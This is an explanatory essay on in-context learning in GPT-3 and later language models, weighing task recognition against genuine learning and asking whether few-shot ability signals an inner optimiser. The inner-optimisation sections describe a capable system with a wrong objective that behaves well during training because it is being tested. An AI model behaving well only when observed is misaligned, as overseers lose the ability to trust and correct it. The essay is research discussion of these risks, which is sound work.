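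A follow-up by the pseudonymous researcher janus, which Nostalgebraist summarises, looked at how the translations failed. Without examples, the model often produced a blank line or more French instead of attempting a translation. When it did attempt one, it seemed to be about as accurate as with examples. In the formula above, the examples had raised r and left a about the same. Janus also compared each prompt with a control that gave no hint of the task. Larger models got a larger share of their few-shot performance from the bare request, and a smaller share from the examples, than smaller models did. This complicates the GPT-3 paper's best-known chart, in which larger models gain more from examples.

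In another test, reported in a comment under the 2021 sequel, GPT-3 had to sort lists of five whole numbers. It succeeded 28% of the time with a plain description, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with a prompt that had no examples but looked like documentation for the programming language Python. The tester thought this counted against calling the effect "meta-learning", since the best prompt contained no extra information about how to sort. They also thought it counted against the view that GPT-3 had learned only "shallow patterns", because the model could evidently sort but often failed to under other prompts.

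A later rerun on a different OpenAI model only partly reproduced the result. That model sorted five numbers well with any of the prompts, so the rerun used lists of ten. The model scored about 60% with either the plain description or the Python-style prompt, but about 25% with 32 examples. On Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, the choice of prompt made no clear difference. The advantage of code-like wording may therefore have been a quirk of GPT-3, but a prompt with many examples can still do worse than a simple request.

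The same tester did think GPT-3 could meta-learn, and objected only that the idea was misleading for tasks such as translation. In a later review of the 2020 post, Nostalgebraist still thought the term had caused a lot of confusion, but withdrew the remark that the paper was just about the least interesting of its kind.

### Scrambling the answers

Xie and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave task recognition a mathematical form. They suppose that each training document has a hidden theme, which a model must infer to predict the rest. In a simplified version, with t standing for a task the model already knows and x for the new question,

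P(answer | prompt) = Σₜ P(t | prompt) × P(answer | x, t).

The examples affect only P(t | prompt), the model's estimate of which task it faces. Suppose each example is ten times as likely under the right task as under its nearest rival. Two examples then multiply the odds in favour of the right task by 100, and ten multiply them by ten billion. A model that is good at recognising tasks should therefore need very few examples. A score that is still climbing after 50 suggests that the model is either bad at recognising the task or doing more than recognising it.

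In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that if the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can pick up those tasks efficiently from a prompt. In their setting, too, the model identifies a task more than it learns one. But this conclusion depends heavily on the starting assumption, because the tasks the model has to pick up were already in its training text.

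Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested the idea by replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Performance barely fell across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. It depended instead on the examples showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. Even random English words as labels worked much better than no labels.

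This is strong evidence that the model recognizes familiar tasks rather than learning them from the examples. But a person who knows what a film review is would probably also ignore a few mislabeled examples, and could still learn a new labeling scheme if the examples were consistent.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) consistently swapped the labels in the examples, so that every positive review was "negative" and every negative one "positive". Small models went on answering as usual, while large ones could follow the swap. In another experiment the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so a model had to work out from the examples what each stood for. This ability also appeared mainly in larger models. Large enough models could also do linear classification, which means sorting items by a weighted sum of their numerical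 features, with labels that gave no clue to the rule. A sceptic can say that the models in the review experiments relied on a familiar distinction between good and bad reviews and only learned new names for it, but that is harder to say about linear classification.

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of test on models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, with random labels to measure recognition and abstract symbols to measure learning. Recognition alone gave respectable scores but did not improve much with larger models or more examples, while learning improved with both. Larger models in the GPT-3 paper may therefore have gained more from examples partly because they were better at learning from them, as that paper tentatively suggested.

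Even then, a model's existing associations with the labels affect its answers. Swapping the labels would make no difference to a learner without preconceptions. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels, even with as many examples as the prompt could hold.

Lu and colleagues (2023) ran more than 1,000 experiments for *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* and found that abilities which seemed to appear suddenly in large models came mostly from in-context learning, together with memory and knowledge of language. If in-context learning can include working out a new rule, this finding makes the abilities only slightly less impressive, though readers often treat it as deflationary.

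### Tasks built from scratch

The label experiments mostly used tasks that would have appeared in a model's training data. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (De Wynter, 2025) avoided this with nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string of symbols contains a given pattern, whether one string is another in reverse, or whether a list of moves joins two parts of a path through a maze. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 each made about 1.89 million predictions from prompts with up to 100 examples.

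Average accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 examples, far more than a model should need to recognise a task. In one condition, de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, so that only the examples could convey the task. Accuracy was very low with few examples, but with enough of them it came close to the accuracy with proper instructions.

Part of that rise comes from learning the answer format. On the maze-joining task, models with no instructions and two examples averaged 9%. Guessing would get half right, so most of those answers must have been in a form the scoring program could not read. With 100 examples they averaged 77%. Learning the format could account for the climb to about 50%, but not the rest.

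The results also varied widely between similar tasks. The models averaged 94% at finding the pattern, which was close to the best possible score because de Wynter had deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data. They averaged 61% at checking reversed strings, while a simple method that copies the labels of the most similar known cases got 72%, though it had 2,000 examples to draw on.

Accuracy fell when the test questions came from a different distribution than the examples. It fell fastest with chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out intermediate steps. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a genuine form of learning but not a robust one. The verdict depends on a strict definition, under which a learner f has learned a task only if

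Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for new data E from any distribution, where ε is the error one will tolerate and δ the chance of exceeding it. Learning theory more commonly tests a learner on data from the same source as its examples, and by that standard several of these results would count as learning.

All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. De Wynter expects these models to do better but to remain uneven and brittle. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

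*Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, that was trained specifically to classify items from labelled examples in its input. Shuffling the labels cut its accuracy from 78.3% to 49.6%, no better than chance, whereas random labels had barely affected the models that Min and colleagues tested. The difference makes sense because this network had no familiar task to fall back on. A transformer can therefore depend entirely on the pairing of questions and answers, but this one did so because its training required it, and GPT-3's training was much less direct.

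### Retrieving a skill and generalising

The objection that the examples only retrieve patterns is largely right about translation and sorting reviews into good and bad. It is plausible for trivia and simple sums, where examples can clarify the request or encourage accuracy but can hardly supply the knowledge. It fails as a general account because models can follow a made-up labelling scheme and can improve at an artificial task even when the instructions are gibberish. GPT-3's own symbol puzzles are an unresolved case, since nobody has shown whether it could already do them.

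A model that uses its prompt only to recognise the task can still apply a skill it learned in training to new cases. A model prompted to translate can translate a sentence nobody has written before, and GPT-3 solved hundreds of sums that did not turn up in a search of its training data. This objection therefore does not imply that language models cannot generalise beyond their training data at all, although people sometimes confuse the two claims.

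*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) gives a counterexample to the stronger claim. The paper disputes the idea that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only stitch together language they have seen. Given the examples 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, a model infers that it should add the numbers and then add one, so it answers 12 for 8 + 3. Nostalgebraist had thought it would be astonishing for a language model to do this kind of made-up arithmetic. The case is modest, since it combines two familiar operations and similar trick sums circulate online, but a model that only repeated ordinary addition would have answered 11.

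Larger studies support a position between the extremes. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu and colleagues, 2025) finds that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but falls short of running an independent symbolic algorithm, which would work the same way whatever the symbols stood for. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 models on tasks that require sensitivity to grammar, using questions unlike the examples in the prompt. How well the models generalised varied greatly, and their training data and methods explained more of the variation than their size did. Models that had trained on computer code generalised better.

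## Is few-shot learning a sign of an optimiser inside the model?

A model that can follow a made-up labelling scheme is learning something while its weights stay fixed. A year before GPT-3, AI safety researchers had described what might go wrong if training produced such a process inside a network. Readers of the GPT-3 paper soon connected its few-shot results to that warning.

### Inner optimisers and their objectives

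*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans or outputs, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training algorithms are optimisers because they search through possible weights for ones that give low error, but the networks they produce usually are not. Similarly, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching itself. Whether a network is an optimiser depends on what it computes internally, so good results alone don't show that it is one.

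Training might, however, find a network that does well by running its own search, for example by predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below"), also known as an inner optimiser. They stress that the term refers to the network as a whole, not to a little agent inside it. The network counts as an optimiser because of the kind of algorithm it runs.

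Programmers choose the training objective, but they don't choose the inner one. Training favours any inner objective that leads to good scores on the training data. Suppose a system is trained to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, a system with the second objective will steer skilfully to a red object instead of the door. Making the inner objective match the training objective is the problem of inner alignment. Choosing a training objective that captures what people want is a separate problem, outer alignment.

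A mismatch between a system's objective and the one it was trained on is dangerous because the system can keep its skill in a new situation while pursuing the wrong objective. A network that stopped working would usually do less damage. Hubinger and colleagues offer human evolution as a loose analogy: natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced brains that pursue other things, as when people use contraception. In the worst case they consider, a capable system with the wrong objective behaves well during training because it is being tested. They thought no machine-learning system of 2019 contained a dangerous inner optimiser.

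Few-shot learning may not be a sign of an optimiser inside GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper describes an outer and an inner loop, which sounds a lot like one optimiser producing another, but the inner loop could be task recognition, and Brown and colleagues did not specify an objective for it.

### The August 2020 debate

In August 2020 Adam Scholl posted notes on LessWrong about an interview with Matt Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind. Botvinick's group had used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on many similar tasks. In one kind of task, the network chose repeatedly between options with unknown payouts, which changed with each game. After the researchers froze the weights, the network still improved during each game. Botvinick described a second learning algorithm as emerging "out of thin air".

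Daniel Kokotajlo found it crazy that learning could continue with frozen weights, and took this as evidence that inner optimisers would be common and hard to avoid. Gwern replied that the same thing happened in other systems, including OpenAI's robot hand and "of course, GPT-3".

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought readers were treating a textbook fact as a discovery. If a player doesn't know which machine pays best, the best policy is to try several and then stick with the winner, so a well-trained network will do that. It has to use its earlier results, just as a network playing the video game Pong has to use the ball's position. Shah was willing to call this learning, and could not imagine an intelligent system without it, but he thought the DeepMind paper gave roughly no evidence that the network contained a search algorithm. Kokotajlo then added a note that he was less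 sure of his first reaction. Another commenter cited research suggesting that such networks track the statistics an ideal player would need, which is more than following a rule of thumb such as "repeat whatever won last".

Abram Demski, who also works on AI safety, observed in his own post that people were quick to see an inner optimiser in the game-playing network but had only speculated about one in GPT-3. He suspected that this was because reinforcement learning sounds like the pursuit of goals and text prediction sounds harmless, and he saw no good reason to treat the two differently. One technical difference was that GPT-3 keeps no separate memory between tokens. Gwern answered that it processes the whole prompt again for each token, so it can recompute whatever such a memory would have held.

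Demski used the weather to show how hard it is to say where ordinary prediction ends and learning begins. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a model trained on the records will predict a second wet day after the first, and nobody would call that learning from the prompt. If rain becomes more likely the longer it has lasted, the model's forecasts on wet days will improve with each wet day it sees, as though it were learning a "rainy day" task from examples. If the patterns keep changing, the model has to work out the current one from recent days, which is close to a general method of learning, but no new agent has appeared inside the model at any of these steps.

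Demski still thought the distinction between locating tasks and learning on the fly mattered for safety. In his reply to Shah, he argued that a model that only locates tasks can do only what it has already learned to do, whereas one that learns on the fly is less tightly bound by its training data and so has more room to be competent at something its developers did not intend. He was unsure which kind GPT-3 was. Its literary parodies were new work based on very little demonstration, but they drew on a vast knowledge of English, and he doubted it could have learned to write them in an alien language.

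Shah's criticism changed Demski's view of the evidence. Demski's post had called the spontaneous emergence of learning algorithms "significant evidence" that inner optimisation was common. He added a correction saying there was only a small amount of evidence, and admitted in the comments that he had not read the DeepMind paper. He still expected inner alignment problems to be frequent, because he saw no reason to expect future systems to stop partway along the range from task location to learning.

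Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper and later discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2021), went further in the same comments. He had long believed that language modelling "ticks all of the boxes necessary to produce mesa-optimizers". Training can change a model's weights only after the model has made its prediction, so if a good prediction requires learning something from the prompt, the model must do that learning itself. To predict what a person will write next, for example, it has to work out what the person is trying to do. This is a good argument that text prediction rewards adaptation, but it doesn't establish that the adaptation involves a search or an objective. Hubinger said he was using "learning" in a deliberately vague sense.

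### Copying from earlier in the prompt

None of this debate drew on measurements of what happens inside a language model. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published such measurements and argued that a simple circuit called an induction head explains much of in-context learning.

The circuit relies on attention, the part of a transformer that lets each position in a text draw on earlier ones. It works in two steps. First, the network attaches information to each token about the token before it. Then it finds earlier places where the current token appeared and raises the probability of whatever followed. If a text has mentioned "Abram Demski" and the word "Abram" comes up again, an induction head makes "Demski" more likely, and it can do this even if the name never appeared in training.

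Olsson and colleagues showed that induction heads account for in-context learning in very small transformers. Their evidence for larger ones was less direct, but induction heads tend to form at the point in training when the model becomes much better at using its context. An induction head is learned and useful, but it only matches and copies earlier text, and nothing in it resembles a search for a good plan.

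### Gradient descent without changing the weights

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) presented a more provocative result. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. The paper showed that attention can produce the same predictions as a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

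Take a learner that predicts an answer by multiplying the question x by a single number w. Its error on N examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

If w starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size η moves it to (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. For a new question x, the learner then predicts

ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

A linear attention layer can compute this sum directly. It multiplies the new question by each earlier question to measure how well they match, then adds up the earlier answers in proportion to the matches. The constant η/N can be part of the layer's fixed weights if the number of examples doesn't change. Linear attention is a simplified version of the attention used in ordinary transformers. It omits softmax, a step that converts the matches into positive shares that add up to one.

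Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the answer is always twice the question, and η is 0.4. Gradient descent moves w from zero to 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so for the question 3 it predicts 2 × 3 = 6. The attention layer reaches the same prediction without computing w. It multiplies each earlier answer (2 and 4) by its match with the new question (1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6), then adds the products and multiplies the sum by 0.2, which gives 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6.

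An induction head would do worse here. It returns a weighted average of the earlier answers, so it can't predict anything above 4, the largest of them, however well it finds the closest match. The gradient step can predict higher values because it fits a rule to the earlier answers.

The perfect result depends on a convenient step size. With the examples (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule, a step of 0.4 overshoots to w = 8 and predicts 24 for the question 3. A trained layer's step size is built into its weights, so it can make this mistake on numbers much larger than those it trained on.

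A layer that can do this won't necessarily learn to do it in training. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random problems with ten examples each, where each question was a list of ten numbers. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions matched those of one gradient step almost perfectly. After correcting for scale, they could average its weights with their hand-built ones without raising the error. Both methods got worse in the same way when given larger numbers than in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows that no other setting of a one-layer linear attention network has a lower expected error on linear regression data of this type, which explains why training finds this solution.

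### From small transformers to language models

The match with gradient descent was weaker in networks more like those used in practice. Trained transformers with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a modified method they called GD++, which transforms the questions as well as fitting the answers. When they restored softmax, the agreement was good but less exact. They expected their results to explain only a limited part of how in-context learning works.

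In 2023, an engineer reviewed the work on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. He had hoped to find an accidental inner optimiser "in the wild" and was disappointed. He found the single-layer result convincing but not very surprising, because one gradient step for a linear model is a simple linear calculation, which is all such a layer can do. He suspected that GD++ fitted the deeper networks partly because it had extra settings to adjust. Von Oswald and colleagues had also put everything needed for the answer in the prompt and trained the network specifically to use it. That is very different from a prompt that lists a few capitals and then asks for Germany's, which the model already knows.

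von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, answered part of this criticism. They trained transformers only to predict the next item in sequences of numbers, much as GPT-3 trained to predict the next token. Early layers learned to join each item to the one before it, which is also the first step of an induction head. Later layers then behaved as if they were fitting a rule to the resulting pairs. A seven-layer transformer's error fell with the length of the sequence in almost the same way as the error of seven steps of a gradient-based method that the researchers had worked out in theory. They had tuned that method to predict well, and had not tuned it to imitate the transformer. From the second layer on, they could also replace a softmax layer with a linear one at little cost, provided each item contained enough numbers.

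The same transformers could solve regression problems from examples, although nobody had trained them to. They had been trained on sequences in which every item helps to predict the next, so they had learned to pair all neighbouring items. In a list of questions and answers, this pairs each question with its answer, but also each answer with the unrelated question after it. These false pairs made the predictions worse, and at first the error rose as examples were added. This is a small, harmless case of the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues had worried about, because the inner process competently pursued an objective that suited its training but no longer suited the task.

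All these networks were small and trained on artificial numbers. Dai and colleagues had made a bolder claim about real GPT models, that they learn from prompts by a hidden form of gradient descent. The engineer who reviewed von Oswald's work was harsher about theirs. Dai's group had shown that the equation for attention can be rewritten to look like a gradient update, but this is true of any attention layer, whatever it has learned. They also found that the changes produced by a prompt resembled those produced by fine-tuning more than random ones, as one would expect of any two methods that improve the answers.

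In 2023, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi tested whether reading examples amounts to gradient descent on them, using LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. If it does, both processes should respond alike when the examples change. They found that the order of the examples affected the two processes differently, and that each changed the model's predictions in a different way. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis for real language models. Their results count against a close match with the kinds of gradient descent they tried, but a model could be running some other learning algorithm.

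More recent work on language models points towards a mechanism closer to task recognition. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt disabled different parts of 12 models to see which parts few-shot performance depended on. Induction heads mattered less than function-vector heads, which compute a compact internal summary of the task in the examples. The difference was greatest in the larger models, though even those were far smaller than today's leading systems. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training. The finding gives no sign of gradient descent, but it doesn't rule out learning, because a summary of the task could either select a skill the model already has or help it build a new one.

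### Adapting, optimising and pursuing a goal

Some people still make the strong claim despite these doubts. In 2025 a LessWrong commenter wrote that "every LLM since GPT-3 has been a mesa-optimizer", citing the GPT-3 paper as evidence that they all search, optimise or learn. Someone replied that this was true only in a weak sense of the word. People use "mesa-optimiser" for a model that adapts to its prompt, for one that runs an optimisation algorithm, and for one that pursues a goal, and the evidence for each is very different.

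Language models clearly adapt to their prompts. If that is enough to make something a mesa-optimiser, the 2025 commenter is right, but so is Shah, who said that any intelligent system would do the same. In that case, calling a model a mesa-optimiser is not by itself a reason for concern. It still matters how much a model's training data limit what it can pick up from a prompt, for the reason Demski gave.

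There is good evidence that small transformers can run something very close to an optimisation algorithm, and that training can produce it without anyone intending it to. Nobody has shown the same for the few-shot abilities of a large language model. Even the small networks poorly fit the definition of a "mesa-optimizer" that Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019. A layer that takes one gradient step multiplies and adds to get the same result as if it had reduced the error, but it doesn't compare candidate rules or calculate the error of any of them. Von Oswald and colleagues used the term more broadly, to emphasise that the network acquires the procedure through training.

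The few-shot result is not evidence that a model pursues a goal in the world. The process in von Oswald's transformers reduces error on pairs of numbers in the prompt. It has no way to represent what its prediction will cause, so it can't select a prediction for its consequences. When its objective is wrong, the result is a bad prediction. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* similarly argues that a system that answers questions very competently but considers only the current answer doesn't steadily push the world in any direction, even if it is misaligned. The post originally defined a broad class of inner optimisers that needed no internal search, but narrowed the definition to exclude such systems after Richard Ngo objected that it covered any highly competent policy.

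A lack of internal search would not prove that a model has no goals either, because the model could pursue them through a large collection of learned habits. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search leads to coherent objectives, but said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for having them. One argument for expecting habits is that search is slow, so training should favour quicker shortcuts. A later commenter found this argument ironic given OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, which use much more computation on each answer and can try several approaches. That is closer to a search for good outcomes than anything GPT-3 did with its examples.
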